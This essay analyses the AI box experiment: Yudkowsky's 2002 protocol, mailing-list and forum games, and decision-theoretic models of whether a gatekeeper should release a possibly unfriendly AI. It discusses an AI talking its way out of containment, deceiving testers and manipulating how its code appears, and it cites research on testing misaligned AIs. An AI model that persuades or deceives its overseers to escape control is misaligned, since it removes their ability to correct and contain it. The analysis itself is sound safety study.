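# Is the AI box experiment a logic puzzle or a roleplaying exercise?

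## The experiment, its rules and the two readings

The AI box experiment is a text conversation between two people about whether to release an imaginary artificial intelligence. One of them, the AI player, speaks for an AI in an AI box, which confines it to a computer whose only link to the world is a narrow channel, usually text. The other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI. The AI player tries to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI, and wins if the gatekeeper agrees before the session ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, played the first games in 2002 and published a set of rules, the protocol, that July.

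People who argue about the experiment often disagree on what sort of exercise it is, though they appeal to the same rules and games. On the puzzle reading, it poses a problem with a definite answer for a fully rational gatekeeper, and the task is to find that answer. On the roleplay reading, it simulates how a real person in the gatekeeper's position would respond, and the task is to observe that response, with no problem to solve.

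### The dispute behind the game

The argument behind the AI box experiment predates the experiment. In October 2000 James Rogers wrote to a mailing list that a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and that nobody had yet given a convincing reason to think its growth would be uncontrollable. Dan Fabulich (2000) replied in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* that even if an AI much smarter than its keepers could not hack its way out, it could convince them to let it out, and given time it would probably succeed, especially if the wider public could hear its case. Cutting off all communication would not help, he wrote, because an AI that cannot communicate is just "a giant space heater" and its owners might as well switch it off. Every version of the box therefore has a communication channel with a person at the other end.

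Two years later, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the protocol in *AI-Box Experiments* with a short dialogue between two unnamed people. Person1 wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. Person2 answers that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a transhuman AI (one well above human intelligence) would talk its way out. Person1 doesn't see how talk alone could persuade someone who didn't want to release it. Person2 replies that the AI "would make you want to let it out", and Person1 answers, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." Person2 then proposes that they settle the matter by acting it out, with Person2 playing the AI and Person1 getting $10 if the AI stays in.

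The two claims do not strictly contradict each other. Person1 is talking about which moves are open to the guard, who can always say "no", while Person2 is talking about what the guard will want to do after the conversation. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the other person really can go on saying no. The essay argues against inferring "no such argument exists" from "I cannot imagine an argument that would move me". A failure to imagine one, Yudkowsky wrote, only means that a person's own search has not turned one up. That is right, but it does little to support Person2, since failing to find an argument is hardly evidence that one exists. Neither side could win by further argument, which is presumably why a bet looked attractive.

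The two of them are arguing about a thought experiment in which a real superhuman AI and a real guard can talk for as long as they need, and everybody's future depends on the guard's answer. What they can run is a game in which two people type to each other for an evening. The game is harder for the AI's side in some respects, because the AI player is human, has a few hours, and can get out only with the gatekeeper's consent. If a human can succeed under those limits, a far more capable mind presumably could too, but a human failure is little evidence of what such a mind could do. However, a gatekeeper who opens the box loses just ten dollars and some pride, which makes the gatekeeper easier to persuade. It would take a further argument to show that a guard who believes opening the box might end the world could also be persuaded.

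How much this gap matters depends on the claim at issue. When Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove, Yudkowsky replied on 7 July 2002 that it was aimed at people who say they cannot imagine anything, even from a transhuman AI, that could convince them against their will. One counterexample is enough to refute such a sweeping claim, provided that the person who made the claim meant it. Colin Hales objected the same day that an AI able to argue its way past its jailer would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing other arrangements, such as sealing off a whole laboratory or training the AI outside the box and putting it in afterwards. All of these are moot if the humans cannot keep the AI in.

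### The protocol

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after playing the part of the AI twice, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. Both let the AI out. Each time, Yudkowsky had promised to pay the other player a sum, called the handicap, if the AI stayed in the box. The handicap was $10 in March and $20 in July.

The game distinguishes the gatekeeper player, the real person at the keyboard who stands to gain the handicap, from the gatekeeper character, the guard in the story who has much more to lose. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the character is by default intimately familiar with the AI project and knows at least as much about the theory of advanced AI as the player does, so nobody can explain a release by saying that the player was portraying a fool.

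The players agree beforehand on a minimum length, usually two hours, and the gatekeeper player has to keep talking throughout. Until that time is up, the AI player can lose only by conceding, so the gatekeeper cannot, for instance, rig the hardware to self-destruct at the first plea for freedom. But the gatekeeper can engage very little. In *ai box role plays*, a thread on the forum LessWrong in which a user called lessdazed offered to play the AI against anyone, one commenter planned to walk away from the screen while the AI talked. Another pointed out that this breaks the rules, but that reading every message and answering each with the same obscenity does not.

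Only a voluntary release counts. If the AI player tricks the gatekeeper player into typing the words of release while answering another question, the AI is still in the box. It also stays in if the gatekeeper character makes a mistake that would free a real AI, such as accepting a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device. This makes the game much stricter than the situation it represents, where a guard's carelessness would be enough. The gatekeeper player also decides what happened. As Yudkowsky explained to Wiik, the AI has not won until the gatekeeper sends the email announcing its release, so the AI player cannot gain by cheating unless the gatekeeper goes along with it.

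Real-world bribes and threats are forbidden. Nothing material may change hands between the players except the handicap, and the AI player may not send anyone to the gatekeeper's house. The AI may still make promises and threats inside the story. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a first-hand account, describes the same rule, which bans physical threats against the player but allows threats within the fiction.

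The oddest rule lets the AI player supply the results of any test that the gatekeeper character runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and within the story the cure is real; the gatekeeper player may not reply that the patients all died. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has gone by. Without a rule like this, a gatekeeper could stall for two hours by asking for things that no human can produce. But the rule also matters to the two readings, because it gives the gatekeeper player and the character different evidence. When the character sees the results of a clinical trial, the player sees only a sentence typed by an opponent who wants to win.

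Provided they keep talking until the minimum time is up, the gatekeeper player may resist however they like. They can argue well or badly, fall back on "simple refusal to be convinced", or drop out of character. Yudkowsky says the two parties are "not attempting to play a fair game" but trying to resolve a disputed question, and if one of them turns out to have no chance, that is a legitimate answer. Afterwards, both disclose only the outcome unless they agree to say more. Yudkowsky calls the results of such games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

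Neither reading fits all of these rules. Letting the player drop out of character would be strange in a simulation of how a guard behaves, since a player who does so is no longer simulating one. It would be just as strange to specify a default character and his level of knowledge if the experiment were only a contest over ten dollars, since the guard's identity would make no difference.

### Strategies, payoffs and what people ought to do

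A few terms from the theory of rational choice make the disagreement easier to state. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where they have to choose. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Game Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions being the winner and feeling guilt alongside money. The expected value of an act is the average of the payoffs it might lead to, each weighted by its probability.

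The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should carry it. If carrying it were instead worth 4, and leaving it worth 2 in rain and 8 in sunshine, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving it would have an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so one should leave it. Similarly, everyone may agree that a helpful AI at large is better than an AI in a box, and that an AI in a box is better than a disaster, but a gatekeeper cannot decide what to do from this ranking alone. The decision also depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are and how likely they are.

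Grüne-Yanoff opens with two hunters. Each must choose between staying on the trail of a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and going off alone after a hare. The questions "So, what should she do? And, what will she do?" are separate. Expected utility theory predicts people's choices badly in many real situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a game in which a chain store faces one local competitor after another. Reasoning backward from the last round shows that the store should never fight a newcomer. Selten reported that mathematically trained people saw the logic but declined to act on it, and that he had met nobody who would play as it prescribed.

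### What each reading counts as a result

If the experiment is a logic puzzle, the question is what the gatekeeper should do. A result is then a correct answer with the reasons for it, and a thousand games would not establish one, any more than a poll of chess players establishes the best move. If the experiment is a roleplaying exercise, the question is what a person in the gatekeeper's position will do. The results are then facts about behaviour, such as how often people give in, which people do, and under what conditions, and nobody can get these from a proof. So a gatekeeper releasing the AI in one game does not refute an argument that gatekeepers should refuse, and a sound argument for refusing does not show that they will.

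The answer to the puzzle depends on whose payoffs go into it. If they are the gatekeeper player's, and include only the handicap and the pleasure of winning, the problem is easy, because refusing is better whatever the AI player types. A forum user quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* took this view, saying they could "type 'No' every few minutes into an IRC client for 2 hours" while reading other web pages. A commenter on *the hardcore ai box experiment*, a LessWrong post about a variant of the game, also thought the original trivially easy for any gatekeeper who wanted to win. With the gatekeeper character's payoffs, the problem becomes a serious choice under uncertainty between outcomes of enormous size.

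Anyone who holds the puzzle reading also has to fix the payoffs before the game starts. Otherwise, if a gatekeeper player releases the AI, a defender of that reading can always say that the player must have valued a good story above ten dollars, and so chose correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard complaint that a theory can never be wrong if its defenders may reinterpret the payoffs whenever it fails.

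An invented exchange shows how much the two readings differ. The AI player writes that the treatment it described last week has cured every patient in trials, and asks what more the gatekeeper needs to see. The gatekeeper player replies, "That may all be true, but you're staying where you are." The AI player asks whether any result would make a difference. The gatekeeper player sends the same sentence again.

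On the puzzle reading, repeating the refusal may well be a correct solution, though a strict examiner would also ask for the reasoning. A working cure shows that the AI is capable, but an AI with terrible intentions and a wish to get out would have supplied one too. If refusing was right before the trials, it is still right after them, and the gatekeeper loses nothing by repeating it. On the roleplay reading, the gatekeeper player has not taken part. A guard who had just watched a ward full of dying people recover would feel something and act on it, perhaps by calling a colleague or lying awake, and might still refuse. We learn nothing about such a guard from a player who has decided to sit out the two hours by repeating one sentence.

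Players have noticed the same split in themselves. In the discussion of *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a commenter planned to play the gatekeeper by precommitting to one fixed refusal for every offer, which amounts to "being bored for two hours". With an actual AI, the commenter would often say that its proposal sounded plausible, then sleep on it and consult other smart people. The commenter added that the game does not allow this. The protocol does let the gatekeeper ask for a week to think, but when the AI player announces that the week is over, the person playing the gatekeeper has not slept on the proposal or consulted anyone.

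The two readings clashed most sharply in *ai box role plays*, where a would-be gatekeeper, confident of beating any human or superintelligence, offered to take on all challengers. One person agreed to play the AI on condition that the gatekeeper act like an actual gatekeeper and not like someone trying to win a game, then withdrew and found "a better sport". Another commenter held that the game is premised on honest roleplay, and that a player who just says no is only pretending to roleplay. The would-be gatekeeper quoted the rule about dropping out of character and also argued, independently of the rules, that a stubborn player is realistic because the job would only be given to people who were serious about keeping the gate shut.

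This argument has some merit. An institution holding a dangerous AI might well script its guards' replies, and a player who flatly refused would then be playing the role faithfully. The reply in the thread was that a real gatekeeper could be persuaded if opening the box had better consequences than keeping it closed, whereas a player who only wants to win ignores every consequence inside the story. Person1's original plan supports that reply, because the plan was to hold the AI until its makers were convinced it was safe, and a gatekeeper whom nothing can convince is not following it.

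The first game in that series ran into a problem that affects both readings. The AI stayed in the box, but the players cut their wager from 50 points of forum karma to 25 because the gatekeeper's decision had come to depend on things nobody had specified. Afterwards the gatekeeper player recommended that future pairs agree in advance on how the AI came to exist, how much it knows about its own origins, and what probability the gatekeeper initially assigns to its being friendly, meaning that its release would be good for people. The puzzle has no determinate answer unless that probability is specified, and an honest roleplayer needs the history to know whom to play.

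## What the designer and the players said it was

Two days after announcing the protocol, Yudkowsky told a correspondent that his experiment worked differently from roleplaying, and asked that any roleplaying version be labelled as such. He was writing to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would take humans beyond their present limits. Several members questioned the experiment between 7 and 9 July 2002, and his answers show what he thought it required. A designer can be wrong about what his design measures but is much less likely to be wrong about its purpose, so anyone whose reading makes that purpose unintelligible needs a good reason.

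### The July 2002 exchange

Michael Wiik objected that the person simulating the AI might lie, and that the first lie could be the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that if the AI player got the gatekeeper to agree to break the rules, that "shows something in itself". It would show something about the person playing the gatekeeper, but it would not solve a puzzle, because a solution has to follow the puzzle's rules. It would also tell us little about a guard in a laboratory, who has no protocol to waive.

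The dialogue that opened Yudkowsky's announcement also suggests that Person1, the doubter, is testing their own convictions. Person2 invites Person1 to "resolve to believe whatever you like", as strongly and as far in advance as Person1 pleases, and nobody asks Person1 to imagine being a guard with different beliefs. The announcement also lists Russell and McFadzean as "experimenter", while the published protocol says they "simulated the gatekeeper". "Experimenter" may only have referred to the scientist in the story. But the protocol itself mixes the two roles throughout, since it gives the player a well-informed guard to portray and then permits the player to stop portraying him.

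On 8 July, Hal Finney said he would never have believed that people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours, and he wondered how firm the commitment had been. He asked what their motivation, "or simulated motivation", was for keeping the AI in the box, and what they imagined would happen if they gave way. A player's real motives might include the handicap, pride, and a belief that boxing works, while the simulated motive is the character's fear of a disaster. If a player lets the AI out after picturing that disaster only vaguely, we learn little about how a guard who pictured it clearly would have acted.

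Finney suggested a public conversation before the game, in which other people would ask the gatekeeper why the AI should stay in and could offer reasons of their own. Readers of the published transcript could then judge the gatekeeper's resolve, and would be more impressed if the gatekeeper later changed their mind.

Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time, but he did not answer the question about motive. He also corrected Finney: the game with McFadzean had taken around four hours, and two hours is only the minimum time the gatekeeper has to listen. If that rule already applied to McFadzean's game, he could have stopped after two hours with the AI still in the box and collected $20. Someone playing only for the money would have left then, so he must have had another reason to stay for about two more hours. Perhaps he was curious, or felt obliged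 to hear the argument out. We still don't know whether he was considering that argument as himself or in the role of a guard.

Later the same day, Anders Sandberg proposed running the experiment as a roleplaying scenario. He suggested that a setting would strengthen the motivation to keep the AI in, which Finney had found lacking, and that a committee or a wider public could replace the lone gatekeeper. Sandberg thought that a group meeting face to face would interact faster, and often in more complex ways, than people typing over the net, with the AI perhaps speaking through a computer link. He wrote that he might try it with his own gaming group, although it could be too easy, because in their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

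Yudkowsky was interested in the results but wanted Sandberg to report them as roleplaying, because "the dynamics of roleplaying are different from the dynamics of the experiment". A roleplaying game, he wrote, should be fair, with either side able to win. But if the experiment had shown that the AI player could never win, "that would have been a fair answer to the question". If the guards always win a game, its organiser will change the rules until it is worth playing, but doing this to the experiment would throw away its result.

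He also suspected that a roleplaying version would let the AI escape by planting a Trojan Horse, meaning something that the humans accept without realising what it will do. The protocol rules this out by counting only a voluntary release. But real guards make mistakes, and a simulation of how they respond to an AI ought to include mistakes. Yudkowsky excluded them to isolate persuasion, which made the experiment less realistic. This counts against the roleplay reading, at least as an account of what he intended.

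Sandberg readily agreed to label his results, but he rejected the description of roleplaying. He replied on 9 July that with experienced players, a good session needs no winners or losers. In his current game, one player had just taken the part of Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, whose agenda had nothing to do with the other characters'. The interest lay in what would happen when the agendas conflicted. Sandberg thought people likewise study the AI in its box "to understand this kind of situation", not because they are rooting for the AI or the humans.

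His rejoinder refutes the argument from fairness. If a roleplaying session doesn't need a winner, a session in which the AI never gets out is as good a result as any other, which is what Yudkowsky wanted for his experiment. Sandberg distinguished this use of roleplaying from entertainment. The posthuman in his own game had no restrictions, which made it "deliciously frightening" to the players but not much use for planning. In a useful exercise, he would let the AI only exchange information. It could offer the humans a piece of code, but it could not run the code itself or stop them from examining it for years. He also ruled out claims that the AI could control a guard's brain through vibrations in its voice.

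What survives of Yudkowsky's distinction, I would suggest on his behalf, has to do with whose convictions are at risk.

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had said that no argument would persuade them, and the game was meant to test that claim. By contrast, nobody playing in Sandberg's group would have taken the Cheney session as a test of that player's own politics.

Unlike a roleplaying group, which normally has a gamemaster to run the setting and rule on what happens in it, the protocol also has the two opponents share the referee's job. The AI player announces the results of tests, and the gatekeeper player judges violations.

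Colin Hales had meanwhile attacked the story by asking how such an AI came to be in a box. He thought that an intellect above human level would have to learn about the world by being in it, just as nobody learns the piano by correspondence without a keyboard, fingers or ears. An AI that had learned outside would in effect be free already, and the one in the box would be a copy. Yudkowsky answered that such questions are moot if humans cannot keep the AI in. That is reasonable if the experiment tests a boast, because the boast made no exception for where the AI came from. It is much less satisfactory if the gatekeeper player is supposed to act as a guard would, because a guard would know how the AI came about and would judge it partly on that basis.

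### Secrecy and demonstration

When a list member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused and said that secrecy was "part of the point". He did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have held out. He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves of that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

Yudkowsky's secrecy is hard to reconcile with either reading. He withheld the reasoning, which would be the whole result of a puzzle, and the transcript, which would be the data from a simulation. Secrecy helps only someone who wants to shake other people's confidence. A commenter on *the hardcore ai box experiment* later described the game that way, as a dramatization of how hard boxing is that was never meant as formal research. That description fits the messages of July 2002 better than "puzzle" or "simulation" does.

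A demonstration whose workings are kept secret persuades only people who trust those involved. Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment* brought the game to the forum of Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction roleplaying game, where a member called gambler1650, writing as a scientist, doubted that the sessions had taken place as described. Another member, Arenamontanus, knew some of the participants and vouched for their sincerity, but still wanted someone to run the experiment properly, without secrecy, and publish it. Arenamontanus compared it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation, since both leave conditions such as time limits rather loosely defined. Finney's public questioning would have met part of the complaint without revealing anything said in the game.

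Arenamontanus also passed on a colleague's counterexample. Real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, and very few get out that way. A jailer works within a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person. Sandberg's committee of gatekeepers would have captured some of this. A lone player represents a guard only in an institution that lets one person open the gate after a conversation. Anyone who treats the experiment as a simulation has to explain why a dangerous AI would be held in such a place.

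### The quarrel over sportsmanship

Yudkowsky's distinction between the experiment and roleplaying did not last on LessWrong. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the forum's reference page on the subject, describes one human roleplaying as an AI and another as a gatekeeper. When lessdazed offered to play the AI against other members, the games were also described as role plays in the thread, though it adopted Yudkowsky's rules. The first of these games took place on 22 January, apparently in 2012, since LessWrong also lists another member's game log from 27 January of that year.

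lessdazed asked the gatekeepers to declare publicly, before playing, that they would keep the AI in. They also estimated, before and after, how well a human and a superintelligence would do at persuading them. This went some way towards Finney's proposal, though nobody questioned the gatekeepers about their reasons. If several of them released the AI, lessdazed wanted permission to say whether the same argument had worked each time. That would have been worth knowing. A single argument that moved everyone might be the solution to a puzzle, or might exploit something that people have in common, while a different one for each gatekeeper would suggest that the results depended on the individuals.

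A user called Sly was the most confident volunteer. He put the chance of any human persuading him to let the AI out at much less than 1 per cent. He put a superintelligence's chance at less than 1 per cent too, because "Words are a weak medium for a committed individual." He offered to read everything the AI player wrote, to play against several challengers and to make the logs public afterwards.

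Sly, the would-be gatekeeper, had an opponent who insisted on a partner who would act as an actual gatekeeper. Sly thought this was backwards, since someone trying not to destroy the world should be harder to convince than someone trying to win a game. When the other player brought up the consequences of keeping the box shut, Sly asked what would happen if the guard believed he was in an elaborate role play with instructions to win.

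This was a clever reply. A laboratory could appoint a guard whom nothing can persuade, and his state of mind would then match a stubborn player's exactly. But this makes refusal realistic by taking the decision away from the guard. Someone else must then decide whether the AI ever comes out, and the AI will presumably have to make its case to that person instead.

The two players also disagreed about the story, disputing whether a boxed AI could provide next week's lottery numbers. When Sly quoted the rule about dropping out of character, the AI player pointed out that it had nothing to do with lottery numbers. A gamemaster would have settled the dispute, but the AI player withdrew in favour of a better sport. Sly replied that the rules expressly approved his strategy, that he would play exactly as he would if he were a real gatekeeper, and that a real gatekeeper would also win.

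Sly was right about the rules. The charge of bad sportsmanship makes sense only in a game that both sides have agreed to keep interesting, and Yudkowsky had told Sandberg that the experiment was not that kind of game. Sly was also close to the ideal subject, because he believed that even a superintelligence could not talk its way past him, the belief Yudkowsky had set out to shake. The AI player who turned him down gave up the chance to test that belief.

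The AI player still had a fair complaint that such a game would establish little. Sly planned to read the messages and spend the session "trolling". Winning that way would have shown that a person can decline to take another person seriously for two hours, which nobody disputed. The member who planned to walk away from the screen expected to beat every human that way, but added that this was not a prediction about an actual boxed AI. People would build such an AI because they wanted something from it, such as a cancer treatment, and a guard who took nothing it said seriously would get no more use from it than from the space heater Fabulich described.

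Another commenter in the thread wrote that nobody could hold out except "a real altruist with strong priors" and the sort of jerk who ruins the game for the other player. Sly asked why winning should make anyone a jerk, and said that if the jerk's strategy beat the AI, he would use it. The altruist and the jerk may type the same refusals for two hours, and both games are recorded as "the AI stayed in", but only the altruist has made a judgment about the AI, which is that releasing it is too dangerous. Anyone using such games as evidence about guards needs to know which of the two was playing, and the outcome alone does not show that.

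Sly never got to prove his point because the only person who accepted his challenge failed to appear, although Sly repeatedly stayed up until two in the morning over about two weeks.

### The game with Normal_Anomaly

lessdazed's first opponent, a user called Normal_Anomaly, had also promised to keep the AI in, but with more modest expectations. Before the game Normal_Anomaly was more than 80 per cent confident that no human could succeed, and more than 30 per cent confident that a transhuman AI could not.

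Another member found the second figure odd. A figure above 95 per cent made sense to them if the gatekeeper meant to type refusals without reading the AI's messages, and one below 5 per cent if the gatekeeper meant to talk to it. A figure in between seemed to require an AI exactly intelligent enough to leave the gatekeeper undecided. Normal_Anomaly explained that it meant having a real conversation and probably not budging, with some chance of being totally convinced. The doubt was about whether the AI would be clever enough to convince the gatekeeper. Normal_Anomaly was forecasting their own behaviour, as a gatekeeper would on the roleplay reading.

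This game ended with the AI still in the box and the wager halved, because the story had left too much unresolved. Normal_Anomaly called the session inconclusive. The players asked readers to settle the reduced wager by voting Normal_Anomaly's comment up and lessdazed's down, and lessdazed invited anyone who found this compromise contemptible to keep downvoting until the score reached minus 50.

After keeping the AI in the box, Normal_Anomaly was 85 per cent confident of doing so again against a human, given a plausible backstory arranged beforehand. Confidence against a transhuman AI had fallen below 10 per cent. The backstory condition was new, so the figures from before and after the game are not strictly comparable. Still, the drop in confidence against a transhuman AI is striking after a win. Normal_Anomaly added, "If the game had been real, there's a good chance I'd have lost."

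That remark is a problem for anyone who counts outcomes, because the game is recorded as a success for the gatekeeper even though the gatekeeper player thought a real guard in the same position might well have opened the box. This is one person's guess about a hypothetical and should not carry much weight alone, but the inconclusive ending supports it. A player who meant to refuse whatever happened would not have needed more facts about the AI. Missing facts could matter only to someone trying to decide as the guard would, and Sly's method could never have produced such an ending.

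Another exchange in the thread helps to explain why the missing history mattered so much. One member could not see how an AI that nobody had confirmed to be friendly could convince anyone, since everything it said and promised was unreliable. The reply was that a gatekeeper who knew anything about how the AI was built would have some idea of how likely it was to lie to escape. If the AI's own words count for little, the gatekeeper has to rely mostly on what they know about its makers and their methods. lessdazed and Normal_Anomaly had not provided that information. Hales had asked about it on the Extropians list, and Yudkowsky could set the question aside only because he was testing a boast.

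Normal_Anomaly also came to doubt the whole idea of boxing, asking why anyone would run a transhuman AI they did not want to take over the world, and what they could learn from talking to it that they could not learn from its source code. The other member answered that people would want the AI's help with curing cancer and much else, but agreed that talking to a possibly malicious AI was a terrible idea.

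Normal_Anomaly advised players to agree beforehand on the AI's history and the initial probability that it is friendly. Doing so would have prevented the confusion, but the two can conflict. Suppose the players agree on a 95 per cent chance that the AI is friendly, and on a history in which a hurried team skipped most of its checks. A gatekeeper player who is solving a puzzle should use the 95 per cent figure because it is part of the problem, while one who is playing a guard would look at the history and stop believing the figure.

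## What a fully rational gatekeeper should do

A solver can't use a probability such as 95 per cent to decide what to do without also knowing the payoffs. With the players' payoffs, the problem is easy because of a feature that the guard's problem lacks.

### The game between the players

Suppose the handicap is $10 and both players care only about money. The gatekeeper player can release the AI or refuse until the end, and the AI player can type anything.

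| | Gatekeeper player gets | AI player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper refuses to the end | $10 | −$10 |
| Gatekeeper releases the AI | $0 | $0 |

The protocol bans every real payment except the handicap, so nothing the AI player types can change the payoffs. Refusing pays the gatekeeper player $10 more than releasing whatever the AI player does, which makes refusing a dominant strategy in game theory. The gatekeeper player doesn't have to guess what the opponent is planning, or even assume that the opponent is rational. A handicap of one cent would give the same answer.

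The answer depends on the players caring only about money. If a release ends the session, a gatekeeper player who values a free evening at more than $10 does best to release the AI in the first minute.

With that proviso the solution is certain, but it has nothing to do with AI. The table would be the same if the AI player were a salesman with two hours to sell a vacuum cleaner to someone who gets $10 for not buying it, or if transhuman AI were impossible. The forum users who said they could type "No" for two hours had solved this problem correctly, but Person2's claim was about a guard dealing with a real AI.

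### The decision inside the story

The guard does not know whether the AI is friendly. Let p be the probability that it is, and count permanent confinement as zero. Let G be the gain from releasing a friendly AI and L the loss from releasing an unfriendly one. Releasing the AI then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is greater than zero when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

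p > L / (L + G).

The fraction on the right is the release threshold, which depends only on how large the loss is relative to the gain. If they are equal, the threshold is one half. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, use payoffs of this kind for a medical decision guided by an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it may want to harm the person it advises. Treating a patient who needs treatment is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0, so it makes sense to treat whenever the chance that the patient needs it is at least one half.

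Most people would count losing everything as a greater loss than a friendly AI would be a gain. Suppose the loss is 99 times the gain, with G = 10 and L = 990. The threshold is then 990/1000, or 99 per cent. If a gatekeeper is 95 per cent sure that the AI is friendly, the expected value of release is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 990 = −40, and the gatekeeper should keep it in. At 99.5 per cent, the expected value is 9.95 − 4.95 = 5, and release is better than permanent confinement.

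The threshold approaches 1 as the loss grows, but it stays below 1 for any finite loss. A gatekeeper who would refuse at any probability short of certainty must either regard the loss as infinite or reject expected value as a guide. Treating the loss as infinite would also rule out running the AI in the first place, because any real box has some chance of leaking.

By August 2015, bortels, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, had posted an argument, written as an informal proof, that the gatekeeper should never release the AI. It compares three actions. Destroying the AI more or less preserves the status quo, which bortels considers acceptable. Releasing it could lead to anything from an existential threat to "maybe glory". Keeping it boxed leads at worst to the status quo and at best to enormous benefits, since its owners can pause it, return it to an earlier state, and ask it for answers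 with proofs people can follow. Bortels concludes that the gatekeeper should keep the AI boxed whatever it says.

This is a reasonable case for caution, but it compares ranges of outcomes without accounting for their likelihood. The same comparison would favour keeping the AI boxed even if it were 99.9999 per cent likely to be friendly. bortels also suggests that nobody may be able to prove the AI trustworthy, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem, on which some true statements have no proof within a given formal system. That is possible, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the AI's trustworthiness is one of the unprovable truths.

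bortels is right that a boxed AI might be useful. If its work in the box is worth B, whether or not it is friendly, release has to beat B instead of zero, and the threshold rises to (L + B)/(L + G). With the same G and L, a gatekeeper at 99.5 per cent should still release the AI if B is 4, because the threshold is then 99.4 per cent. If B is 6 the threshold is 99.6 per cent, and the AI should stay where it is.

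The formula compares release with permanent confinement, but a guard today seldom has to choose between those two and can keep the AI confined while studying it. Suppose a friendly AI passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, an unfriendly one passes 2 per cent of the time, and the guard will release the AI only if it passes. If the probability that the AI is friendly starts at 95 per cent and B is set back to zero, the chance that the AI is friendly and passes is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The chance that it is unfriendly and passes is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The plan is therefore worth 0.855 × 10 − 0.001 × 990 = 7.56, minus any loss from the delay, compared with −40 for immediate release.

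A good test also helps a guard who is already above the release threshold. At 99.5 per cent, immediate release is worth 5 and testing first is worth about 8.86, so the guard should test first unless the delay would reduce that value by more than 3.86.

The test has to be hard for an unfriendly AI to pass. If unfriendly AIs passed as often as friendly ones, a pass would leave the guard's estimate unchanged at 95 per cent. In this example, the test is worth running only if an unfriendly AI passes less than about 17 per cent of the time. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to keep that rate low by testing an AI without letting it know whether a task is real. If a misaligned AI has imperfect recall and faces enough tests, it either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid being caught. Resetting the AI, as bortels suggests, would be one way to limit its recall.

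Fudenberg and Liang study a different safeguard, limiting how much the AI can influence. In their model the AI's report must agree with what its user already knows, but this gives little protection. Suppose the user knows that 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the AI learns of a trait that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. If everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger one does, a misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with what the user knows, and the user treats the larger group instead of the smaller one.

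The user can limit the damage by revealing to the AI only a trait that singles out a small part of the population. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the trait singles out 1 per cent of them, the AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. A user who gives enough weight to the worst case should tell the AI nothing. A laboratory could also take a middle course, such as letting the AI run one greenhouse and checking the results, but the gatekeeper in the experiment can only release the AI or refuse.

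The protocol also leaves the gatekeeper without a useful way to test whether the AI is friendly. The AI player supplies the results even when the gatekeeper examines the AI's source code, because Yudkowsky assumes an AI advanced enough to rewrite its code and "manipulate the appearance of its own thoughts". An unfriendly AI can therefore pass any test that a friendly one can, and studying it only gives the gatekeeper more statements from the AI player.

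### What talk can add

In their survey of theory and experiments on communication, Blume, Lai and Lim describe a setting where informed players can send messages before others decide. The messages do not directly affect payoffs, but they can let decisions depend on what the informed players know. Economists call this cheap talk when the sender can say anything and the receiver cannot check it.

Cheap talk can be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows a number and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number lies in. The more similar their preferences are, the more the receiver can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information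 Transmission"*, repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist.) For example, a finance minister can learn something from an adviser who wants slightly more spending than the minister, because the adviser doesn't want the budget to be wildly wrong either.

A boxed AI has no such reason for restraint if it wants to get out whether or not it is friendly. Suppose that friendly and unfriendly AIs both want release and can type the same things. Under the gatekeeper's rule for responding, every possible conversation has some probability of ending in release. Both kinds of AI will choose a conversation with the highest probability, so all the conversations that actually occur must have the same probability of release.

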